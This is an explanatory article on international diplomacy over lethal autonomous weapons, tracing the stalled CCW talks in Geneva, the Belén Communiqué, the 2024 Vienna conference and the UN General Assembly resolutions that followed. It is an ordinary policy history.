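# The Belén Communiqué and the 2024 Vienna conference: treaty diplomacy on autonomous weapons alongside the REAIM summits

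## Why did governments take autonomous weapons outside the UN talks in Geneva?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents often call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to restrict them, mainly in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By the end of 2022 those talks had produced no agreement to negotiate new law, and some governments began to organise elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in February 2023 and Austria hosted a global one in Vienna in April 2024, both to build support for a treaty. Over the same years, a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) sought voluntary commitments on military AI in general.

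### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish drone that carries three pounds of explosive. Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presents it as proof that autonomous weapons already exist, citing a 2021 UN report that Kargus in Libya "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. (The quoted words don't establish whether the drones or a person selected the fighters.) When used autonomously, such a drone is launched with a description of what to attack, and its sensors and software determine what fits. The person who launches it may not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is a central concern in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Delegations in Geneva provisionally agreed in the CCW Group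 of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) that a weapon can still count as autonomous if its target is described in advance.

Most military AI falls outside this definition. Armed forces also use AI to plan supplies and sort intelligence, neither of which involves applying force. A remotely piloted drone doesn't meet the definition either, because its pilot chooses the target. Decision-support software comes closer to meeting it. Such software can suggest targets, as Israel has reportedly used it to do in Gaza, but a person then decides whether to strike. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the working definition in the Geneva talks excludes this software. The Costa Rica and Vienna conferences dealt with autonomous weapons, while the REAIM summits covered military AI as a whole.

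### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or its remains. The first three date from 1980 and cover undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons. Member states added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and rules on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Supporters of new law on autonomous weapons at first hoped for a sixth protocol.

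Member states held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them despite its name. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles for the discussions. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an early 2023 Just Security article by two Human Rights Watch staff members, still described those principles as the last substantive agreement from the talks.

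Governments took autonomous weapons outside the CCW largely because it decides by consensus, without voting. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) quotes a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". States submit proposals, the chair works them into a draft, and delegations review it. If one delegation objects to a passage, the others can drop it, soften it until the objection stops, or lose the whole text. The same rule covers the agenda, the group's mandate, the number of days it meets and its final report, so a state that dislikes the direction of the talks has several chances to stop them.

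The rule shaped the meetings of 2021 and 2022. In December 2021 the GGE had to report to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and could have opened negotiations. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Russia and other opponents of a ban kept the group from submitting a report. At the conference, most states called for a binding instrument, but a few objected, and the group was only instructed to "consider proposals" for ten days in 2022.

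The first five of those days came in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions. Without an agenda, the group could not meet formally. Delegates spent two days on the dispute and the remaining three in closed informal sessions with no procedural standing. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, describes this as obstruction, but the official CCW *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) confirms that the group met informally from 9 to 11 March.

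In July the group adopted a report that listed the rival options, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures, without choosing one. It recommended almost the same mandate for the following year, changing the task from considering proposals to "intensify the consideration" of them. Germany wanted twenty days of meetings in 2023, and most states agreed, but Russia and a few others did not, so the number of days remained undecided.

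The CCW may not have to decide by consensus. Rosert (2021) argues in *Majorities, Not Consensus* that consensus is more a tradition than a written requirement. The conference that adopted the convention in 1980 took no vote because delegates could not agree on how to vote, and later meetings treated that as a precedent. In 1995 UN lawyers advised that this failure to decide had created no rule and that member states could choose another procedure. Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority. However, the GGE had consensus written into its mandate, and member states kept the practice. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a conference in November 2026 at which any single country could still block an agreement.

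### Which states resisted a treaty, and why

Russia holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In September 2026, a Russian delegate said this position had not changed, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also presents the weapons as an improvement on soldiers. In July 2022, its delegation told the GGE that machines cannot "panic", and Cuba replied that a capacity for panic might be a good thing.

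The United States was willing to accept new texts as long as they did not bind it. In 2022 it submitted a paper on "principles and good practices" with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The British also proposed a document explaining how existing law applies. American and British delegations have argued that automated target identification spares civilians by making attacks faster and more precise. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology probably gives the best reply, which is that this argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones now. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear-cut settings, more civilians could die even though each strike is more accurate.

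Human Rights Watch counts Israel among the states that opposed a binding protocol in 2021, and Just Security names India as a consistent opponent of negotiations. Opposition rests on states' interests as well as their arguments. Klare notes that Russia and the United States both plan to integrate autonomous weapons into their arsenals and are reluctant to accept real curbs on them. He also says both countries advocate a code of conduct, though that description fits the United States better than Russia.

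Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law is enough. It already forbids attacks on civilians and inherently indiscriminate weapons, so an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is illegal now, and Russia sees no need for new rules. Supporters of a treaty respond that the law was written for human decision-makers and does not settle how much of the decision must be left to a person. The ICRC also takes this view, saying that the law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers".

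### What supporters of a treaty wanted

Their usual answer is meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and control a weapon well enough to answer for the force it applies. How much is enough remains in dispute. Proposals tend to turn the phrase into limits that a commander can check, such as the types of target, the area, and the duration and scale of use. A commander has a fair idea of what will happen if a weapon is confined to tanks on an empty stretch of desert for half an hour, but not if it is sent to search a city for armed men over several days.

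By 2022 most CCW members favoured some version of the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. They disagreed over which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and any that target people directly. A group of European states, including the Netherlands, proposed prohibiting only weapons that lack human control altogether. A broad prohibition would drive away states that are building such weapons, while a narrow one mostly repeats existing law and makes it easier to question the need for a treaty.

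There was also the question of whether an agreement should be legally binding. A binding instrument, whether a new treaty or a protocol to an existing one, obliges only the states that join it. A political declaration is a promise with no legal force. Declarations are quicker to produce, and military powers will sign them. Human Rights Watch concedes that non-binding texts might help to standardise what armies do, but objects that they would also legitimise any autonomous weapon that followed the guidelines.

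### Two ways around Geneva

Governments had faced a similar deadlock before. In the mid-1990s, CCW members tightened their protocol on landmines but could not agree on a ban. In October 1996, Canada brought together 75 states that wanted one, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Only states that endorsed a declaration committing them to that goal could take full part in the final negotiations, while others could observe. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but no vote was needed, and 121 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway used the same method after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference declined to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The first meeting took place in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008.

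The other route runs through the UN General Assembly. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, the last of them in Vienna. In 2016, 123 states voted in the Assembly to convene negotiations, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in July 2017 with one vote against and one abstention. The Netherlands had challenged the final text, and under a consensus rule a single objection would have blocked it. Costa Rica and Austria followed this precedent when they called conferences on autonomous weapons to gather support before any negotiations.

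A stand-alone process is fast, and opponents can't dilute the text because they must accept the goal before they get a say. In the landmine and cluster munition talks, campaigners and survivors took part almost as equals of governments. But a stand-alone process starts without the UN's authority, and its sponsors have to persuade each participant to come. The General Assembly has that authority and 193 member states, while the CCW has fewer than 130. It also lets opponents attend and vote. In its 2017 talks on the nuclear ban treaty, negotiators shut campaigners and the ICRC out of the closed meetings that settled the wording.

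Both routes risk losing the states that matter most. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munition treaty, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks. SIPRI warns that rules on autonomous weapons would have limited effect without the large military powers, and that the GGE is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control. Rosert adds that opponents sometimes change their position after repeatedly hearing the case for a ban, but they have to attend the talks for this to happen.

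Human Rights Watch replies that the earlier treaties changed behaviour well beyond their members. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in negotiating the ban, and by 2022 its members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks. This is good evidence that a treaty can have an effect without the great powers. It is weaker evidence for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because those same powers are investing heavily in them. Support for the earlier treaties has also weakened. By March 2026, ThePrint reported, European states were leaving the landmine treaty over threats from Russia. The CCW has also produced a ban of its own, the protocol on blinding lasers, which was agreed before the weapon had spread.

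### From the 70-state statement to the conferences

At the close of the December 2021 Review Conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they would consider a path outside the CCW. On 21 October 2022, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons for 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by majority vote. It was the first such statement in the Assembly. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published the text and signatories in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022).

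The signatories included Austria and Costa Rica but also the United States and the United Kingdom, and they accepted weaker wording to get that breadth of support. They called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" but did not mention a treaty. They backed the narrow form of the two-tier approach, which prohibits only weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law. They listed "control, judgement and involvement" together as terms for the human role and admitted that states understand such terms differently. Russia, China, India and Israel did not sign.

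The 70 states stayed in the Geneva talks. They praised the CCW's work and urged its members, together with all UN members, to address the issue more intensively. The GGE met again in March 2023, and the governments that wanted a treaty kept attending. They looked outside the talks for a forum where one state's objection could not stop the others from stating a common position.

The signatories also welcomed plans for a Dutch meeting on the responsible military use of AI and a Costa Rican one on autonomous weapons. The Dutch meeting became the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023, where governments issued a voluntary call to action. The Costa Rican conference followed on 23–24 February 2023 and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for a treaty. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, *Arms Control Today*, April 2023) gives the correct dates for these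 two meetings but puts them in the wrong order. Austria held its Vienna conference on 29–30 April 2024, fourteen months after the Costa Rican one.

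## What did the Costa Rica conference of February 2023 agree?

Delegates from Latin America and the Caribbean agreed that the world needs a treaty on autonomous weapons and that they should work together to start negotiations. They did not specify where or by when governments should negotiate, or which weapons the treaty should prohibit.

### The meeting in Belén

Costa Rica, which has no army, hosted the conference with a local NGO, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM). Most accounts place it in San José, the capital, but Project Ploughshares' event notice, *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives the venue as Belén de Heredia, a nearby town, which explains the communiqué's name.

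Thirteen countries from outside the region attended as observers. Just Security lists Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States, two of the main opponents of a treaty, therefore heard the case for one, but only the region's delegates adopted the text.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegates by video that nine years of attempts had produced no rules, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023). Spoljaric Egger (2023), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* for a treaty containing the ICRC's two prohibitions, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. She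 also reminded delegates that many of their governments had helped to bring about the nuclear ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty, and had kept a weaker CCW text from undermining the ban on cluster munitions.

Stop Killer Robots held its own conference in San José over the three days before the government conference. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign, counted 68 campaigners from 29 countries. Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told the closing session, "We cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, notes that Costa Rica let campaigners make statements and sit on panels at the government conference.

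### The communiqué, clause by clause

Costa Rica contributed the full text of the communiqué to the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The text is about a page long, with eight paragraphs of background followed by four actions.

Delegates described the risks in general terms. They wrote that new technologies "pose concrete challenges" to peace between states and reopen the question of what part people should play in war. The harms they named were displacement, civilian injuries and deaths, the destruction of civilian objects and the further dehumanisation of warfare. They did not mention arms races, hacking or drug gangs, all of which Costa Rica raised in a submission to the UN a year later.

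The Belén Communiqué mentions meaningful human control three times. Delegates called it "paramount" for preventing dehumanisation and keeping individuals and states accountable, and they made it the purpose of the treaty they wanted. They did not say how much control is enough, but their wording is firmer than that of the 70-state statement of October 2022, whose signatories had not settled on one term for the human role.

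The delegates based the case for new rules partly on "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision of humanitarian law under which people caught up in war keep the protection of those principles even where no treaty covers their case. Supporters of a treaty like the clause because it lets them object to a weapon on moral grounds without showing that it breaks a specific rule. In the same sentence, the delegates wrote of "an urgent need for new prohibitions and regulations", which closed off the opposite argument a government could draw from the clause, that the law already has a safeguard for new weapons.

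The main action is to promote "the urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty combining prohibitions with regulations (the two-tier approach). The others are to participate actively and build common positions; to work with international organisations, campaigners and academics; and to keep discussing recommendations the region could promote in the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

The delegates acknowledged "the need for further actions" to work together to promote a negotiation, which is a weaker commitment than the headlines suggested. They did not agree to negotiate, and no government took on a legal obligation.

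### What the delegates left open

*Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), a comment by the British campaign group Article 36, welcomed the communiqué but conceded that it sets no specific roadmap. The communiqué also sets no deadline and does not define an autonomous weapon. Delegates did not specify which weapons to prohibit, although Spoljaric Egger had proposed two categories to them.

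A more detailed text already existed. In July 2022, thirteen CCW delegations, eight of them from the region, had proposed a draft Protocol VI. Its sponsors said it would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot predict, explain or understand, and would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of others. The communiqué mentions this draft but does not endorse it.

Disagreement within the region is the likely reason. Cuba and Argentina both made submissions to the UN in 2024. Cuba wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Argentina, which had changed government since the conference, insisted that no measure should limit a state's right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies. A definition that satisfied both would have been hard to write.

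The delegates also disagreed about the venue. They put the CCW first and mentioned other forums only as places where they might promote recommendations. Amnesty International welcomed "the decision to work in alternative forums" in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), but the delegates had made no such decision. At the conference, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, while Argentina was still calling the CCW "the appropriate forum" in 2024. They could all accept a text that named no venue.

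### How many states adopted it?

Twenty-nine states from the region took part and, by most accounts, 33 adopted the communiqué. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a statement by New Zealand campaigners, gives both figures and names all 29 participants. Spoljaric Egger later also gave the figure as 33, in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch wrote "more than 30", which fits 33 but not 29.

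The higher figure is probably a count of the whole region, since the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) has exactly 33 members. The attendance of 29 states is well documented, and the four missing from the list of participants are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may have endorsed the text remotely, or the organisers may simply have included them. Adoption by all 33 is likely but unproven, because the official text lists no adopting states and Just Security's "nearly every country" suggests a number slightly below 33.

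### Why the Caribbean states mattered

Most Caribbean states could observe the Geneva talks but not take part in decisions, because they did not belong to the CCW. CaribMagPlus reported that only four members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) belonged to it in July 2023. Jamaica's ambassador, Wallace (2023), spoke for CARICOM's 14 UN members in *First Committee General Debate*, and each of them has a vote in the General Assembly equal to Russia's. Supporters of a treaty could therefore hope for about ten more votes there than in Geneva, from countries with little stake in building the weapons.

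Article 36 wrote at the time that the communiqué brought these states into the discussion and made political work outside the CCW normal. But Melanie Regimbal of the UN's disarmament office said the idea was to bring them into the CCW itself, as Richards (2023) reported from Trinidad in *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”*.

### The regional meetings that followed

The Ibero-American summit of 25 March 2023 is the clearest case of Belén's influence. Meeting in Santo Domingo, the leaders of 22 countries issued a communiqué in which they said they were echoing Belén and copied most of its wording. The commitment now came from heads of state and government instead of delegates. The summit also added Spain, Portugal and Andorra, as well as Nicaragua, one of the four states absent from Costa Rica. The leaders inserted references to human rights law and to non-state armed groups. However,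 the Spanish original, SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), calls for "negotiation" where Belén calls for "urgent negotiation". The UN's English translation includes "urgent", which overstates what the leaders agreed.

Other regional bodies took up the subject that year. In her speech *Regulating autonomous weapons*, Orr (2023), the ICRC's director for the Americas, lists a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué from the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. She places them after Belén in a series of developments, which shows that they came later but not that Belén prompted them.

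Luxembourg's conference in April 2023 did not result from the Belén meeting. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an American non-profit, announced it in a newsletter on 1 March, five days after the Belén meeting closed, and governments rarely arrange conferences that quickly.

CARICOM's conference in Port of Spain, on 5–6 September 2023, has a closer connection. Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, was one of the opening speakers, according to CARICOM (2023). The conference's declaration is also much more specific than Belén's. As quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), the Caribbean governments committed to working for a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". These prohibitions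 are close to what Spoljaric Egger had requested in Costa Rica, and Orr repeated the request in Port of Spain. Under such a treaty, an army might still use, within limits, a drone that picks out tanks on its own, but not one that picks out soldiers. Belén's wording doesn't make clear whether either drone would be allowed.

The Caribbean governments also named the General Assembly as a place to pursue the issue. They asked for a treaty that covers policing, border security and the risk of weapons reaching criminals and terrorists. The Geneva talks had largely neglected these subjects in favour of the law of war. The governments also wanted money and training so that small states could take part in negotiations. Stop Killer Robots and SGI helped organise the Port of Spain conference, and the campaign's role may explain some of the difference from Belén. Barbados departed from the campaign's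 line by telling the meeting that the weapons could offer significant military advantage, though it also warned of losing human control.

The Philippines hosted an Indo-Pacific meeting in Manila in December 2023, and Sierra Leone hosted West African governments in Freetown in April 2024. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) groups the declaration by ECOWAS, the West African bloc, with those of Latin America and the Caribbean as "strong". Belén may have been a model for both meetings. But the Philippines and Sierra Leone had already co-sponsored the draft Protocol VI with Costa Rica in July 2022, so their conferences may have resulted as much from that earlier partnership.

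### The 2026 deadline

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. He restated the call in the 2024 United Nations report, saying the treaty should prohibit weapons that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, and should regulate the rest. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be prohibited, his proposal is narrower than CARICOM's. On 5 October 2023 he and Spoljaric Egger jointly urged governments to open negotiations and finish them by 2026.

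The deadline did not come from the delegates at Belén, who set none and listed Guterres among those who had already "repeatedly called upon States to negotiate". At most, they gave him evidence that a whole region would support him.

Guterres had no power to impose a date, and governments did not meet it. In August 2026, with no treaty in place, he and Spoljaric Egger renewed their appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines autonomously targeting humans. Al-Monitor (2026) adds that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, although an ICRC official said armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In the appeal, which the ICRC published, the two leaders said the gap between the technology and the rules had widened since 2023.

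### Resolution 78/241

In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2023, Costa Rica announced that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, and said this was in line with what governments had agreed in the Belén Communiqué. This is good evidence that the communiqué gave the sponsors a justification, but weaker evidence that the resolution depended on it. The delegates at Belén had not agreed to seek a resolution, and Austria had delivered the 70-state statement in the First Committee four months before they met.

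The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. Either could have blocked it alone in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

With this vote, governments asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems autonomous weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was to report at the Assembly's next session and annex the replies in full. They also asked him to invite views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, which gave groups outside government a formal place in the process. They did not open treaty negotiations. The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 1 February 2024 and accepted replies for the report until 25 May. Austria held its Vienna conference during that period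 and described the results in its own reply.

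## What did the Vienna conference of April 2024 conclude, and what followed at the UN?

Austria, which chaired the Vienna conference, concluded that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate the rest and work urgently for an international legal instrument. The participating governments did not negotiate a common text. The UN General Assembly then held consultations and voted on further resolutions, but the decision on whether to negotiate stayed with the members of the CCW in Geneva. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

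### Who came to Vienna

More than 1,000 people attended "Humanity at the Crossroads" on 29–30 April 2024, including delegates from 144 states, according to Austria's later submission to the UN. That is more states than the 128 that belong to the CCW, the treaty under which the official talks take place. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) reports that the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke and that Pope Francis sent a message.

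After two opening discussions among ministers and invited experts, four panels covered the future of conflict, human control and legal accountability, human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and relations between people and technology. Austrian officials moderated with colleagues from Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which had hosted regional conferences, and from the Netherlands, which had hosted the first REAIM summit. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists more than 50 delegations that then took the floor, including all five permanent members of the Security Council but not India or Israel.

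### The case for acting, and the dispute over where

Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's foreign minister, called this "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Governments tried to control nuclear weapons only after the United States had used them, but he thought they could still act before autonomous weapons spread. "The preventative window for such action is closing," he said, as quoted in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* (Klare, 2024).

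The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on enforcement. Nuclear weapons require scarce material and a large industry, whereas some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). This easy access is a reason to agree on rules early, but it also makes them harder to enforce against criminals and armed groups.

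Responding to the claim that existing law is enough, Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric Egger agreed that states already have obligations but said that humanitarian law has always adapted to new technology. She again called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. She added that treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them, so a few refusals should not discourage the rest. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* also reports a Norwegian minister's view that the law is not an "empty room" but needs a binding instrument to clarify how it applies.

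The sharpest disagreement was over the venue. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, said in his keynote speech that the CCW was "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to move negotiations to the General Assembly. He also answered two common objections to a treaty. He said a treaty would not stop a country from building defences against autonomous weapons, and that governments could negotiate one without first agreeing an exact definition, since the biological weapons treaty doesn't contain one. The British government had declined to adopt a definition, arguing that it would be "a gift to our adversaries".

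The Dutch diplomat who chaired the GGE defended the Geneva talks. "We can't work miracles," he said, but he argued that the group could build on years of work and included the important military powers. His speech, in den Bosch's *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, also describes a more ambitious mandate. In 2023 CCW members had instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was to finish preferably by the end of 2025 and report to the Review Conference in 2026.

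In den Bosch's account of the March 2024 session was less encouraging. Some delegations insisted on a precise definition of the weapons, others wanted only a general description, and some thought the group needed neither. He proposed that the group first settle how existing law applies, then what practical measures would ensure compliance, and only then whether new law was necessary. This order would let a state that opposed a treaty prolong the first two discussions so that the group never reached the third. He called the regional conferences "of immense value", but he hoped they would strengthen the work in Geneva, whereas Aguirre wanted to replace it.

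### Did any state speak against a treaty?

Klare reports that most states at the conference, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Pakistan and Peru, supported negotiations, preferably in the General Assembly. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States said the CCW remained the best forum. He does not describe any of these seven as rejecting a treaty outright in Vienna, though he lists the United States, along with Russia, among the countries that had blocked binding restrictions in Geneva.

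A state can prefer the CCW and still support a new treaty. Chile appears in Klare's first group, but its 2024 submission to the UN asked for a new protocol to the CCW, as did Bulgaria's. Australia was more clearly opposed, telling the UN that it did not currently support negotiating a binding instrument or a parallel process for doing so. Canada was undecided and said it was unclear what gaps in the law a treaty would fill. These positions come from *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), a review by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

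### The chair's summary

Schallenberg's closing summary identified a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable" and regulate all others. The ethical criterion goes further than the 70-state statement of 2022, which would have prohibited only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. A government that considers it wrong for a machine to choose which soldiers to kill could invoke this criterion against a weapon that kills only soldiers.

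Austria wrote that "targeting people is a most pressing ethical issue", but it did not list weapons that target people among those to prohibit, or settle which weapons are ethically unacceptable. It warned that a weapon that sorts people into groups could inherit bias from its data. It also warned of dehumanisation, a lower threshold for using force, and escalation when one side's machines react to the other's.

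Austria wanted prohibitions and regulations "to preserve the human element in the use of force". Its own submission to the UN ties the familiar limits on targets, area and duration to the operator's understanding of the weapon and assessment of the place where it will be used. For example, a commander who knows that a system confuses tractors with armoured vehicles would have to keep it away from farmland, or not use it at all. Austria also proposed to prohibit weapons that select and attack people in a way that violates their "dignity and worth". States could still dispute whether every weapon that selects and attacks people does this. The ICRC's simpler ban would avoid that dispute because it has no such condition.

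The chair's summary ends by affirming "our strong commitment" to work urgently with all stakeholders for an international legal instrument. Austria issued the summary as its own account of the conference. The delegates had not negotiated the wording, and attending did not commit them to it. Austria sent the summary to the UN Secretary-General and invited states to endorse it after the conference. Some news reports nevertheless attributed the commitment to the whole group, as the word "our" suggests. The Belén Communiqué can more credibly be read as a statement by governments, because the region's delegates adopted it themselves.

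By August 2024, 32 of the 144 states that attended had endorsed the summary, according to Automated Decision Research. Vienna therefore cannot fairly be cited as 144 governments calling for a treaty, though the other 112 were not necessarily opposed to one. Each government had to decide separately whether to endorse the summary, and some that wanted a treaty may have disliked a particular passage or seen no need to sign. In the same review, 35 submissions to the UN clearly supported a binding instrument, already more than the number of endorsements, even though most UN members had not sent a submission.

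### The Secretary-General's report

In the summer of 2024, Guterres published the report that resolution 78/241 had requested. Automated Decision Research counted 58 replies from states and groups of states. Forty-seven supported some form of prohibition or regulation, and 27 considered the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum. Only 12 mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people, although Guterres and the ICRC both treated this as the central moral question.

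In their replies, governments also disagreed about what the law already requires. Brazil argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires meaningful human control, because an attacker has to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the harm to civilians. Australia said the law contains no express requirement for human control and opposed making it a standard. Both may be right, since a rule can require a judgement without specifying who or what must make it. A treaty could settle that point, which is a better argument for one than the claim that no existing law governs autonomous weapons.

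China wanted to classify autonomous weapons as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and ban the unacceptable ones, on the model of the blinding laser protocol. It also insisted on consensus and on keeping the word "lethal". Austria rejected that word because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

In his conclusions, Guterres called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and repeated his 2026 deadline. He supported work in both venues, urging CCW members to complete their mandate as soon as possible and encouraging the General Assembly to continue its own discussions. He also suggested that states could hold informal consultations. The UN report's summary of states' views mentions the Vienna conference only once, in a sentence on regional and international meetings, and his conclusions do not mention it. Vienna probably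 had little influence on his conclusions, because he had been making the same appeal since July 2023.

### Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

That autumn, governments took up his suggestion of consultations. Austria and 26 co-sponsors presented a second resolution, and the First Committee adopted it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62. The sponsors asked for two days of informal consultations in New York, to be held "in full complementarity with" the GGE's work. They noted Guterres's calls for a treaty but did not ask states to begin negotiating one.

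Campaigners were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* blames "a small number of highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the text. The sponsors could have outvoted those states in the First Committee, where no state has a veto. They probably accepted the changes to keep a wide majority and to avoid the charge that they were undermining the Geneva talks. Bargaining therefore continued under majority voting, because a treaty's supporters still wanted the military powers' support.

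The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could take part, so states outside the CCW had the same standing as its members. The ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could also take part. The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Costa Rica gave a briefing on the regional conferences, and the GGE's chair reported on the Geneva talks. At a side event, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School presented research on how using the weapons could violate human rights, a subject the GGE had largely left aside. The resolution gave participants a mandate only to discuss the issues, not to negotiate.

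A further resolution followed in 2025, and in October 2026 the First Committee voted again. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, compared with 161 in the committee's 2024 vote. Support was therefore very broad in 2024 and had hardly changed two years later. The 152 votes for resolution 78/241 are not directly comparable with these figures because they were cast in the full Assembly. The same states belong to both bodies, but the number that vote differs.

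### A common text in Geneva

Meanwhile, the GGE made more progress than Tallinn and Aguirre had predicted. Its Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" of possible elements for an instrument and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research.

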